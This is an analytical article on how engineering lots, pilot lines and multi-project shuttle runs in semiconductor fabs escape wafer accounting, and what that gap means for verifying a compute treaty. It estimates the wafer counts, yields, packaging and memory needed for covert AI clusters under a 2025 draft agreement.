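# Engineering lots, pilot lines and shared shuttle runs in treaty accounts of chip production

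## What are these wafers, and why do product accounts leave them out?

A compute treaty is an international agreement that would limit or monitor the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). No such treaty is in force. Many people who have drafted or studied one want to start at the chip factories, because only a few can make advanced AI chips and a chip is much easier to follow from the factory than to find later. The natural thing to count there is the silicon wafer, the disc that carries a batch of chips through production. Inspectors could count the wafers that go in and the wafers that come out, and ask about any difference.

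This is not hard for ordinary products, because factories keep such records anyway. Other wafers are used to test a change to the process, belong to a line that develops the next process, or carry small designs from many customers at once. These research wafers go through the same kinds of machine as ordinary ones, and many come out covered in working chips.

### Counting wafers

A chip factory, or fab, prints the same rectangular circuit many times across a wafer. Each rectangle is called a die, both before and after it is cut from the wafer. The fab prints with masks, patterned plates that mark where to deposit, diffuse or remove material. Each such step takes one mask, according to the survey *AI/ML Algorithms and Applications in VLSI Design and Technology* (2022), and a chip needs many steps, so every design needs a whole mask set. For the most advanced processes, a mask set costs millions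 of dollars, so small customers like to share one.

Wafers move from machine to machine in lots, usually of up to 25. A wafer start is the release of a blank wafer into the process. From then on, the manufacturing execution system, the software that runs the factory floor, records the lot's type, owner, history and route (the list of steps ahead of it). Some wafers break or fail an inspection on the way, and the share that reaches the end is the line yield. The die yield is the share of dies on a finished wafer that work, and this is usually what people in the industry mean by "yield".

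A wafer account puts these records into one line:

> wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + change in wafers still in process

Suppose a hypothetical fab starts 10,000 wafers a month and each wafer spends three months on the line. The fab should have about 30,000 wafers in process, which is the start rate times the time in process (queueing theorists call this Little's law). If a month begins with 30,000 wafers in process and ends with 30,200, while 9,700 are finished and 100 are scrapped, the account balances, because the 9,700 finished, the 100 scrapped and the 200 added to the line equal the 10,000 started.

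A theft would show up in the accounts. If somebody secretly removes 300 finished wafers, the books come up 300 short. The fab can record the missing wafers as scrap, but then scrap jumps from 100 to 400 on a product that has lost about 1 per cent of its wafers every month for a year. The equation alone proves little, because a bookkeeper can always balance it by adjusting the scrap. It becomes useful evidence because an inspector can test each term against the product's long history.

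Experiments have no such history. Suppose the same fab starts 400 wafers for experiments. By the end of the month, 120 have finished, engineers have broken 90 to look at cross-sections under a microscope, and 190 sit on a shelf half-finished while somebody decides what to do next. These figures also account for every wafer, but nobody outside the team can tell whether 90 is unusually high, and the 190 have no due date, so Little's law gives no figure to check them against. Lots also change identity. Engineers split one into several to try different settings and merge what is left, and sometimes they strip a used wafer and start it again, so one disc counts as two starts.

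### Engineering lots, pilot lines and shuttle runs

An engineering lot is a lot that a fab runs without a sales order, to develop or test a product, process or machine. In a typical case, engineers suspect that a slightly shorter etch would reduce defects, so they give 12 wafers the old etch and 13 the new one, and compare them. If the defects show up straight after the etch, they can stop there. Such a partial-flow lot yields no working chips unless someone resumes it later. If they need to know how the finished chips behave, they run the wafers through every step. This full-flow lot may leave the fab with 25 wafers of working chips, and the chips from the new etch may be better than the ones it sells.

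A pilot line is a production line, sometimes an entire fab, that a company builds to develop a process before volume production. Much of its work is running the same test chip week after week, changing one thing at a time, until enough dies work to justify moving the process to a bigger plant. Speed matters more than output on a pilot line. Ramamurthi, Kuhl and Hirschman, who studied production control in research fabs, start from the need to reach the market quickly and list prototyping among the stages that a company has to shorten. They judge a way of running the fab by whether it meets due dates and how long lots take, not by the number of good wafers per month, which a manager of a volume fab would look at first.

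On a shuttle run, or multi-project wafer run, several customers' designs share one mask set and the same wafers. A typical customer is a university class. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes a course that takes students from a specification through verification, layout and final checks to a manufactured chip. They can then package the chip or bond the bare die directly onto a circuit board. Such a class would struggle to pay for its own mask set and has no use for a whole wafer of chips. On a shuttle run, it can buy a small rectangle of the shared pattern and receive only its own dies.

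### Where research wafers go in the books

Ziarnetzky and Mönch (2016) write that in most fabs, production lots and engineering lots share the same expensive equipment, but only the production lots go to customers. They compare three ways of planning production. The first simply assumes that engineering work reduces the capacity left for products, so engineering wafers appear in the plan only as lost machine hours. The second includes demand for engineering wafers, but only as a total for the whole planning period.

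Both approaches are reasonable for planning. A planner wants to know how much product the fab can deliver and at what cost, and doesn't need the details of an etch experiment. Financial accounts can miss these wafers too. A company generally books an experiment as research spending and lists in inventory only what it expects to sell, so a tray of good chips from a full-flow lot may not appear in stock. A pilot line may have no product to report. A shuttle wafer with thirty designs on it doesn't fit an account with one row per product, and the fab may well file the whole run under a single code.

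A treaty inspector, by contrast, needs to know whether a given wafer could have yielded working AI chips and, if so, where they are now, regardless of whether anyone meant to sell them. That requires an account of every wafer start, with or without an order. For each lot, the inspector also needs to know which mask set the fab used, how far the lot got through production and what happened to each wafer, including any dies that left the building. Much of this is already in the manufacturing execution system, but the summaries that planners, accountants and investors use leave it out. Fabs would need to track scrap more carefully than they otherwise have reason to, because a chip that fails a commercial speed test may still compute well enough for somebody who cannot get chips any other way.

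### The November 2025 draft agreement

These needs can be tested against a full treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles with commentary. Its writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it is safe. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid the largest training runs and monitor AI chips through an inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body.

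Article V covers chips in use. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 accelerator, or 989 trillion half-precision operations a second. Any group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, in one place or on one network, must be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. The number also follows from training time. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, above which the draft requires approval for a training run. They need two years to reach 10^24, above which it forbids the run. But 16 is a tiny quantity for a fab, because one wafer holds several dozen dies the size of an H100.

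Article V also treats broken, defective and surplus AI chips as functional until the Technical Body has certified their destruction, and it bars parties from destroying chips without oversight. Applied in a fab, this rule would require a certificate for every scrapped wafer with finished AI dies on it. But Article V is about gathering chips into monitored facilities, and the paragraph containing the rule doesn't define when a die on a wafer becomes a chip.

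Under Article VI, production monitoring starts with the fabrication of logic chips and the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them, and continues through testing, packaging and assembly. Inspectors would track all new AI chips until they reach a declared cluster, and production would halt wherever tracking proves infeasible. The article covers plants "potentially producing AI chips", which might well include a pilot line. It leaves precise definitions and monitoring methods for an annex. The commentary adds that AI chips are easy to distinguish from other chips by their large memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. That is true of finished products, but the memory joins the logic die only at packaging, so an inspector looking at a wafer has only the circuit layout to go by.

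Read literally, Article VI imposes strict monitoring on engineering samples, the working chips from development lots that a company supplies for testing before release. Article V allows small groups of chips to go unmonitored, but Article VI has no such exemption, and a new AI chip must be monitored until someone installs it in a declared cluster. A sample on a test bench may never be installed in one, so inspectors would have to follow it from bench to bench until its certified destruction. Article VI also allows the coalition's Executive Council to cap the yearly production of AI chips, but has no rule on whether samples count towards the cap.

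Article VIII restricts research, including advances in fabricating AI-relevant chips and designing faster or more efficient ones. The Technical Body would classify such work as either controlled, meaning it may continue under monitoring, or prohibited. A pilot line for a new generation of AI chips would almost certainly fall into one of these categories. An engineering lot that fixes a defect in an old process is less clear, since it is arguable whether a better yield on an existing chip is an advance in fabrication. In either case, the article governs what people may investigate, but it does not limit the number of wafers or cover the working chips that permitted research produces.

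None of the draft's fifteen articles has a rule for research wafers. Article IV lets the Technical Body grant carve-outs from the training limits, for medical technology and self-driving vehicles among other things, but there is no similar provision for chip production. The omission does not show a decision to exempt research wafers, because the draft leaves a lot of detail to annexes. Under Article III, the Technical Body can also propose changes to definitions and safeguard protocols, which any member of the Executive Council can veto. A rule exempting research wafers, capping them or requiring their declaration could therefore be added without an amendment.

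### Fabs in the verification literature

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements, including the November 2025 draft. Six of the eight include some tracking of chip production, three include fab inspections and two include production caps. No category in the comparison covers research wafers. This omission matters because their argument relies heavily on production tracking. They reason that if every new chip enters a monitored facility, governments have to search for hidden computing capacity only once, when the agreement begins. Searches work badly at small scale. Satellites can reliably detect a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling. Later searches would therefore tend to miss a small batch of accelerators that left a fab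 under an engineering label.

Proposals for inspections differ in what the inspectors would check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they determine how many chips a plant makes and whether production conforms to any agreed hardware rules. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives two examples of such rules, a maximum number of chips and a restriction to authorised designs. The maximum only works once somebody has decided which chips count. The restriction would be awkward to apply to a shuttle run full of designs that no inspector has seen before, or to a pilot line whose test chip keeps changing.

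Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the fullest account of inspections, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They estimate that fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits would confirm that each plant has the capacity it claims and does no unauthorised production. An inventory audit could in principle cover every lot on the floor, including research lots, and so come close to a complete wafer account. Scher and Thiergart also want inspectors to test "chips in development", but only to confirm that the chips contain whatever control mechanisms the agreement prescribes, with no back door, and not to count them. They leave the details of production tracking to future work.

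*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the same concern about back doors. For the security processors that would enforce rules on AI chips, it proposes testing every unit independently and imaging a small random sample in detail to compare the silicon with the design. That would catch a doctored chip but not an extra one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a hypothetical regime that includes accountancy reports on AI chips at cutting-edge fabs and continuous monitoring of the perimeter and gates. Gate monitoring is attractive for research wafers because a guard who checks everything that leaves does not need to know what kind of lot it came from, although the guard does need to be able to recognise an AI die.

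*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to police a ban on AI research, comes closest to the subject. One of these is to monitor chip fabrication to check that new chips do not come from restricted research. Chipmakers see much of their customers' designs, and inspectors could also take apart a finished chip to work out its performance. A chip that performed better than expected would then reveal forbidden development work. An engineering lot of an old, permitted design would pass this check, because it involves no restricted research and its chips perform as expected. Yet fifty H100s from such a lot, kept together in an undeclared room, would be three times what Article V allows.

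## How many wafers would matter to a compute treaty?

Two wafers are enough to make fifty H100s. Estimating the number of wafers requires the dimensions of the chip and wafer and an assumed defect rate. The number is small for most quantities of chips that would matter to a treaty.

### Good dies per wafer

The usual estimate of how many dies fit on a wafer is

> dies per wafer = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

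where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of one die. The term πd²/4S divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and πd/√(2S) takes off the incomplete dies around the rim. Leading-edge fabs use 300 mm wafers, and NVIDIA (2022) gives the area of the H100's die as 814 mm². That makes 86.8 minus 23.4, or 63 whole dies.

This is only an approximation. AnySilicon, a trade site with a calculator based on the formula, tells users to get the final count from the foundry (the company that runs the fab). De Vries (2005), in *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, examined how the accuracy of such formulas varies with a die's area and proportions. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) gives a figure of 72 H100s per wafer, 14 per cent more than the formula does. An inspector in a fab could count the dies on the actual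 layout, but somebody drafting a threshold has to use an estimate.

Many of the 63 dies on a wafer will not work. If fatal defects land at random and independently of one another, the share of dies with no defect, called the Poisson yield, is e^(−DS), where D is the number of defects per unit area and S is the die's area. At 0.1 defects per cm², an H100 die has 0.814 defects on average, and 44 per cent of dies have none. A wafer then yields about 28 good dies, and a lot of 25 wafers about 700.

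The 0.1 is illustrative, though reasonable for a mature process. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* uses the same figure for the 5-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most advanced AI chips. AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* reported 0.09 for TSMC's older 7-nanometre process three quarters into volume production. The result is very sensitive to this number, and also to what counts as a good die:

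| Defects per cm² | Good dies per wafer if any defect is fatal | If defects cluster | If half the die tolerates defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 42 | 43 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 32 | 42 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 19 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Clustering raises yield because several defects then fall on the same die instead of spoiling several dies. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) accounts for this with a negative binomial model, in which yield is (1 + DS/α)^(−α) and a smaller α means tighter clusters. The table uses α = 2.

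The last column includes partly defective dies that can still be sold. A full H100 die has 144 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do the arithmetic, but the product ships with 132 of them switched on, or 114 in a cheaper version. The die also has spare cache, and connections for six stacks of memory where the product uses five. A defect in any of these areas need not ruin the die. If such areas make up half of it (a guess), a wafer yields 42 saleable dies and a lot about 1,050. A covert project could also use dies too defective to sell as either version, such as one with only 100 working multiprocessors, which has three-quarters of the arithmetic units of the best H100.

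The bottom row is closer to a pilot line early in the life of a new process. An entire lot at that stage might give 27 good H100-size dies, or about 200 on the more favourable assumptions. Yield improves before volume production begins, but outsiders can't easily tell by how much. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reported that the company's 2-nanometre process, then two quarters from mass production, had fewer defects than earlier processes at the same stage. Because that comparison is relative, it doesn't show which row of the table applies.

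### A 2026 accelerator

The H100 dates from 2022. According to NVIDIA, its 2026 successor, Rubin, joins two dies in one package, each as large as the printing equipment allows. That limit is the area a lithography machine can expose at once, which *CATCH* (2025), a tool for estimating the cost of multi-die chips, gives as 33 by 26 mm, or 858 mm². HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each Rubin die at around 800 mm².

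At 800 mm² per die, a wafer holds 64 dies. With 0.1 defects per cm², about 29 of them work, enough for 14 two-die packages. At the full 858 mm², a wafer holds 59 dies, of which about 25 work, enough for 12 packages. Pairing halves the number of accelerators but causes no further loss if the dies are tested before they are joined. Without testing, only about one package in five would have two working dies.

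But each package counts for far more than an H100. Scher and colleagues convert chips into H100-equivalents by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 for the H100. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* lists the two-die Rubin at 33,300 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, which gives 33,300 × 4 = 133,200, or 8.4 H100-equivalents. NVIDIA advertises up to 50,000 trillion for inference (running a trained model), which would give 12.6 H100-equivalents, but the draft agreement counts only dense arithmetic, so 8.4 is the safer figure. Even that may overstate the chip's performance for training at 16-bit precision.

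On this measure, two Rubin packages come to 16.8 H100-equivalents, which exceeds the draft's limit for undeclared chips. A Rubin wafer carries about 120 H100-equivalents, and a Rubin lot carries about 3,000, over four times as many as an H100 lot.

### Treaty thresholds in wafers

The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is based on training time. Larger quantities matter because of the search for hidden clusters, since smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a cluster of 100,000 chips would be easy to find but are unsure about one of 1,000.

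The table converts these quantities into wafers at 0.1 defects per cm², assuming that any defect ruins a chip, and adds a row for one lot of H100s. The last column gives the time needed to perform 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for a training run.

| H100-equivalents | H100 wafers | Rubin wafers | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | under 1 | under 1 | 2 years |
| 700 | 25 | 6 | 17 days |
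| 1,000 | 36 | 8 | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 357 | 83 | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 3,570 | 830 | 3 hours |

The times come from scaling the draft's figure of two years for 16 H100s. That is about 11,700 chip-days, so 700 chips would finish in 17 days. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at half their peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. At 30 per cent of peak, 700 chips would need four weeks. The bottom rows are the least reliable because a very large cluster loses time passing data between its chips.

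The H100s from one engineering lot could therefore complete a forbidden training run in under a month. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 operations. The same 700 chips could perform that many in about 50 days. The draft's limit is lower, at 10^23 operations, for further training of models that already existed when the agreement began, and the chips would pass it in 40 hours.

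These wafer counts will also shrink if AI research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 36 wafers' worth of chips today would take 12 next year and four the year after. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly to stop this decline. Without such a restriction, a wafer threshold written into a treaty would soon be too high.

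### A model fab

These quantities can be compared with the ordinary work of a hypothetical fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month, 15 per cent of them for engineering. Both numbers are illustrative, and the next section compares the 15 per cent with measured shares. The size is plausible for a large advanced plant. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates chip supply, puts TSMC's shipments of its 5-nanometre family at about 576,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2025. That is 192,000 a month, nearly five times as many as the hypothetical fab starts.

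The fab would start 6,000 engineering wafers a month, or 240 lots. If all of them went through the full process with H100 masks, they would hold about 168,000 good dies. That is a ceiling that no real fab would reach, because many engineering wafers stop partway through the process and others carry phone processors or test patterns.

A diversion could be a small share of the fab's output. A thousand H100s need 36 wafers, which is 0.6 per cent of the engineering wafers the fab starts in a month and less than 0.1 per cent of all its wafer starts. Ten thousand need 6 per cent of a month's engineering wafers. A hundred thousand would need 60 per cent if the fab made them in one month, or 5 per cent if it spread the work over a year.

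Ordinary losses are as large as some of these figures. If the fab scraps 1 per cent of its 34,000 production wafers, it loses 340 a month, almost enough for 10,000 H100s. If the account allowed an error of 1 per cent of all starts, 400 wafers, enough for 11,200 H100s, could go missing every month. An inspector looking for 1,000 chips needs to know what happened to individual lots, because 36 missing wafers would not stand out in any plausible monthly total.

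### What a bare die still needs

Wafers are also cheap. Epoch AI's median price for a 5-nanometre wafer is $17,500, so a lot costs about $440,000, less than the price of 16 finished H100s in 2025. The gap between wafer and chip prices is partly the seller's profit and partly the further work a die needs after it leaves the fab before it can be used.

Somebody has to test the dies on the wafer to find the 28 good ones and cut them out. Each H100 die needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 80 gigabytes in all, to supply it with data fast enough. An advanced packaging line then mounts the die and the stacks side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin slab of wiring that connects them. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The finished package needs another test, a circuit board, a server with fast networking, and power and cooling. An H100 draws up to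 700 watts, so 700 of them need about half a megawatt before counting other equipment.

Logic dies make up about 13 to 14 per cent of component costs across the chips of the four largest AI chip designers, according to Epoch AI. By late 2025, memory accounted for 63 per cent and packaging for 15 per cent. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the same four companies used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but about 12 per cent of its most advanced logic wafers. A stray lot of AI dies is therefore one among many lots of other chips in the fab, but on a packaging line nearly everything is an AI chip and there are few customers.

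Epoch AI assumes that these steps take about ten weeks from finished logic wafer to shipped accelerator. Testing and cutting take one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight. An inspector who notices a missing lot soon after it leaves the fab may have two months to find it before anyone can train a model on its chips. However, a violator could store the dies until the search ended.

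### Would shortages stop a small run?

Packaging and memory have both been scarce, and memory is the scarcer in 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* projects CoWoS packaging capacity of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. In mid-2026 the market research firm TrendForce gave a higher estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 at TSMC and another 50,000 to 60,000 at outside packaging companies. TrendForce expects the severe packaging shortage to begin easing by 2027.

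If an interposer takes up three times the area of an H100 die, about 15 fit on a wafer by the same formula as before, so 700 accelerators need 47 packaging wafers. That is about 0.05 per cent of a month's capacity, even on Epoch AI's lower figures. Ten lots' worth, or 7,000 accelerators, would need about 0.5 per cent. A packaging company could fit either job into its schedule.

Memory is harder to come by. In April 2026, Samsung, one of the three companies that make HBM, said it had sold all the capacity it had prepared, according to Digital Today. Its memory chief expects significant shortages until at least 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix warn AI-driven memory shortages could last until 2027*. By August, the makers had reportedly committed their whole output for 2027, though it-daily's *DRAM Shortage Looms as Major Memory Makers Reportedly Sell Out 2027 Capacity*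 attributes this to unnamed industry sources. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* likewise describes a shift from earlier packaging and power constraints to a shortage of memory and advanced logic.

However, "sold out" means that a large new customer can't get a contract; small quantities are still traded. In September 2026, a 36-gigabyte module of HBM3E, a recent generation, cost about $2,100 on the spot market, against a reported $300 to $400 under long-term agreements, according to IntuitionLabs. Seven hundred accelerators need 3,500 modules. If that type suited the chip, they would cost about $7.4 million at the spot price, which a government could easily afford. Modules for 7,000 accelerators would cost about $74 million, which is still affordable, but a buyer probably couldn't get 35,000 modules on a thin market without moving the price and attracting questions.

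A violator who planned ahead could stockpile HBM and avoid the spot market. Epoch AI's *FAQ* estimates that about 38 per cent of the world's HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024 did not go to the four big designers. Epoch AI links this to reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling before American export controls took effect. That share also includes other buyers and errors in the estimate, so it doesn't measure the stockpile. But the whole market was worth about $7.5 billion that quarter, and memory for a few thousand accelerators would be a tiny part of it.

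Shortages thus constrain an outsider much more than a company that already has memory and packaging on order. Such a company could divert enough of both for a few hundred accelerators and hide this by reporting slightly higher packaging losses, since a failed package can ruin the die and memory inside it. Several thousand accelerators would require a larger diversion or a stockpile.

A different design could avoid HBM, and an inspectorate that tracked only HBM would miss it. *Another Giant Leap* describes the Rubin CPX, an accelerator that instead uses 128 gigabytes of cheaper graphics memory and performs 20,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second. By the draft's formula, each one counts as about five H100-equivalents. Its memory delivers only 2 terabytes a second, a tenth as much as the standard Rubin's, which would slow many kinds of training.

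## How much of a production fab's work is engineering lots?

Published figures for engineering's share of the work in a production fab range from 5 to 30 per cent. Some measure machine time and others lots or wafers, and several are values researchers chose for simulations. The model fab's 15 per cent of wafer starts is within this range, but no fab operator seems to have published a recent measurement to confirm it. Accounting for chip production under a compute treaty also requires knowing how many of the engineering lots are full-flow.

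### Four kinds of engineering lot

Ziarnetzky, Mönch and colleagues (2019) sort engineering lots into four types in *Integrated Planning of Production and Engineering Activities in Semiconductor Supply Chains*. Two of the four authors work for Infineon, a German chipmaker, so these types probably resemble what a real fab runs.

| Type | Steps | Purpose | Working chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product development | The full route | Develop a new product | Yes |
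| Technology development | Selected metallisation steps | Develop the process | Not from blank wafers |
| Machine verification | Up to the second visit to lithography | Check that a machine works | No |
| New machine | Up to the second visit to lithography | Test a machine before it joins the line | No |

Lithography machines print the pattern of each layer. A lot that tests one of these machines stops when it reaches lithography for the second time, with one printed layer out of the dozens that an advanced chip needs. Metallisation lays down the wiring that connects the transistors, mostly late in the route. On blank wafers it produces wiring without transistors, but if the wafers already carry transistors from an earlier lot, the same steps might do much of the work left to finish the chips. An inspector therefore has to know where the wafers in a partial-flow lot came from, as well as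 which steps they went through.

Product-development lots are the main concern. In the model they go through every step in the fab, some of them more slowly than usual, and then continue to the packaging plant as ordinary products do. Ziarnetzky and colleagues assume for simplicity that no chips from engineering lots can be sold, but they add that saleable samples exist in practice. A wafer account that made the same assumption would count chips as unsaleable when customers might already be using them.

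The same researchers set engineering lots at 10 per cent of all lots in process: 5 per cent for technology development, 3 per cent for product development and 1 per cent for each of two kinds of machine test. Engineering's share of wafers is lower because its lots are smaller. Production lots in the simulation have 48 wafers and most engineering lots have 24, while a lot that verifies a machine has two. Out of every 100 lots, the 90 production lots hold 4,320 wafers and the 10 engineering lots hold 218, or 4.8 per cent of the total. Only 72 wafers, 1.6 per cent of the total, are on a full route.

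If a third of the model fab's engineering wafers were on a full route, its ceiling of 168,000 good H100 dies a month would fall to about 55,000. The true figure would be even lower with this mix, because partial-flow lots leave the line sooner and so make up a larger share of the wafers a fab starts than of the wafers in process at any moment.

### Where the 30 per cent comes from

Ziarnetzky and colleagues also write that engineering lots can consume up to 30 per cent of a fab's capacity, citing three works published between 1995 and 2011.

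The earliest is Atherton and Atherton's textbook *Wafer Fabrication* (1995). The next is *SLIM*, a 2002 article by Leachman, Kang and Lin about a scheduling project that cut the time Samsung took to make memory chips from more than 80 days to under 30. Samsung introduced the system between 1996 and 1999, so any figure from the project would date from those years. Slides by Leachman, Kang and Lin (2020), also titled *SLIM*, list non-production work among the things a fab should schedule but give no share for it. The most recent of the three is Crist and Uzsoy's *Prioritising production and engineering lots in wafer fabrication facilities* (2011), which compares scheduling policies on a scaled-down simulated fab rather than surveying real ones.

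Any measurement behind the 30 per cent may therefore be about thirty years old. The figure is also given as "up to" 30 per cent, which is a maximum and doesn't show what a typical fab does. It has some support from the two Infineon authors, who repeated it in 2019.

A wafer account counts wafers, but capacity here means machine time, and an engineering wafer can use far more of it than a production wafer. Chung and Huang (2002), in *Cycle time estimation for wafer fab with engineering lots*, simulated a fab in which some machines process up to six lots at once. An engineering lot has to go through these machines alone because its recipe differs from the other lots' recipes. Small lots are also inefficient. Hallas, Kim and colleagues (1996), in *An Investigation of Operating Methods for 0.25 Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found in a simulation that lots of 12 wafers raised costs and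 lowered output compared with lots of 24, mainly because operators had to set up the machines more often.

In *Optimizing Engineering and Production Lots During Product Transitions in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Manda and Uzsoy (2019) give an engineering lot 800 minutes on a machine and a production lot 80, because engineers have to configure the machine for an engineering lot and stay with it. Their system has a single machine, and they say it does not represent any actual fab. Partial-flow lots, by contrast, use little machine time because their wafers skip most of the route.

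The conversion from capacity to starts is simple. If an engineering wafer uses r times as much machine time as a production wafer, and engineering takes a share c of all the machine time in use, then

> engineering share of wafer starts = c / (c + r(1 − c))

With c at 30 per cent, engineering accounts for 30 per cent of starts if both kinds of wafer use equal time. The share is 46 per cent if an engineering wafer uses half as much time as a production wafer, and 4 per cent if it uses ten times as much. The model fab's 15 per cent corresponds to r = 2.4, which is plausible for a fab whose engineering lots are mostly small and run alone, but the same 30 per cent of capacity is consistent with very different shares of starts.

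Figures for wafer starts are scarce. Chung and Huang's fab starts 4,000 wafers a week, and they treat one of its five products, with 5 per cent of the starts, as engineering. Hallas and colleagues, who came from Texas Instruments, the industry consortium SEMATECH and Clarkson University, put "test wafers" at 10 per cent of starts in the best practice of 1995 and thought 20 per cent perhaps more typical. By test wafers they meant nearly everything that isn't product, including the monitor wafers a fab runs to check its machines, many of which only ever carry a plain film. Twenty per cent is therefore too high for engineering lots alone, although a complete wafer account would have to cover the monitor wafers as well.

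If engineering lots were 5 per cent of wafer starts, the model fab would start 2,000 engineering wafers a month instead of 6,000. The 36 wafers needed for a thousand H100s would then be 1.8 per cent of the month's engineering starts rather than 0.6 per cent.

### How engineering lots move through a fab

FabTime (2006), which sells software for tracking how long lots take, says that development lots run in a production fab are often small, sometimes a single wafer. They are split and merged, and an operator may have to call an engineer before starting the next step, which leaves the lot on hold. Poor early yields make the lots smaller still.

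A fab may also reserve a machine for development lots, or set aside a long block of time for an experiment. If the results are urgent, the lot goes to the front of every queue, and somebody may carry it by hand between machines while the next one stands idle waiting for it. FabTime's readers have regularly ranked development lots among the ten main causes of delay in their fabs.

Chung and Huang estimated the size of the effect by simulating a fab, using data from a real one in Taiwan with 236 machines and routes of 276 to 345 steps. They simulated 240 days and discarded the first 60, when the line was still filling up. They first ran all five products as ordinary lots. Then they treated the smallest product, at 5 per cent of starts, as engineering lots, which had priority at every machine and didn't wait for a full batch. Its average time in the fab fell by 36 per cent, from 22,007 minutes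 to 14,193, or from about 15 days to 10. (The paper gives the drop as 57.4 per cent, which doesn't match its own figures.) The other four products took between 4.8 and 12.5 per cent longer.

This speed affects any check based on Little's law. If ordinary lots take three months and engineering lots are 36 per cent faster, an engineering lot comes out after about 58 days. An inspector who applied the three months to the model fab's 6,000 monthly engineering starts would expect 18,000 wafers in process and find fewer than 12,000, even if none had been removed. Partial-flow lots would widen the gap, and held lots would narrow it. The law still works, but the inspector would need a separate time for each kind of engineering lot, and these times are much less stable.

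The slowdown of ordinary products is a poor guide to how much engineering a fab is doing. In Chung and Huang's fab, eight engineering lots a week caused the slowdown. If the effect is roughly proportional, a ninth lot would add only about 1 per cent to the time other products take, and a broken machine could easily add as much.

Fabs have commercial reasons to run more engineering lots despite the delays. Ziarnetzky and Mönch write that production may bring in large revenue, while engineering increases future output. Ziarnetzky and colleagues tested this on a simulated fab and packaging plant over 52 weeks. The conventional plan reserved two 8.4-hour blocks a week on the lithography machines for engineering, or 10 per cent of the week. The alternative planned engineering lots together with products, and let completed experiments add to later capacity. It released more engineering lots, and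 profit rose by about 14 per cent when the fab was moderately busy and by up to 23 per cent when it was nearly full. Part of that gain follows from the assumption that experiments improve the process, though fabs presumably run them because they expect this.

Engineering lots are also hard to forecast. In the same model, planners know the exact demand for them only for the current week, because engineers request them at short notice. A fab that had to tell an inspectorate in January how many experiments it would run in October could make an honest mistake. The supply of engineers is a limit as well as machine capacity. Crist and Uzsoy found that the number of engineers available, and how flexibly a fab can deploy them, changes how well each scheduling policy works.

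### Wafers on hold

Lots on hold cause the most trouble for anyone counting wafers. Rastogi (1999), in *Increasing Experiment Velocity in a Production Environment*, studied Intel's D2 fab in Santa Clara, which made Pentium II processors for sale while it developed two generations of flash memory on the same lines. D2 capped the number of experimental wafers in the fab at any one time. But a lot on long-term hold stopped counting towards the cap, and the clock that measured its time in the fab stopped too. Engineers could therefore make room for new experiments by putting old ones on hold. They could later return the held lots to the line, which upset the schedule.

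Rastogi calls the policy a loophole, though perhaps a necessary one, and reports that D2 was still debating whether held lots should count. Although the engineers had no inspector to deceive, they wanted to run more experiments than the cap allowed, and this made the fab's own figure for experimental wafers too low.

Due dates would help expose forgotten holds, because a lot left on a shelf for months would show up as late unless somebody changed its date. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) describes a fab where schedulers give every lot an internal due date, including engineering lots with no customer order.

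### Who decides that a lot is engineering?

The manufacturing execution system usually stores an owner code for each lot. FabTime tells its users to sort lots by this code, using values such as "mfg", "eng" and "dev", to compare the speed of production and development lots. Some fabs use the same codes for both, and FabTime suggests that they sort by product or product family instead. This only works if the development version has its own product code.

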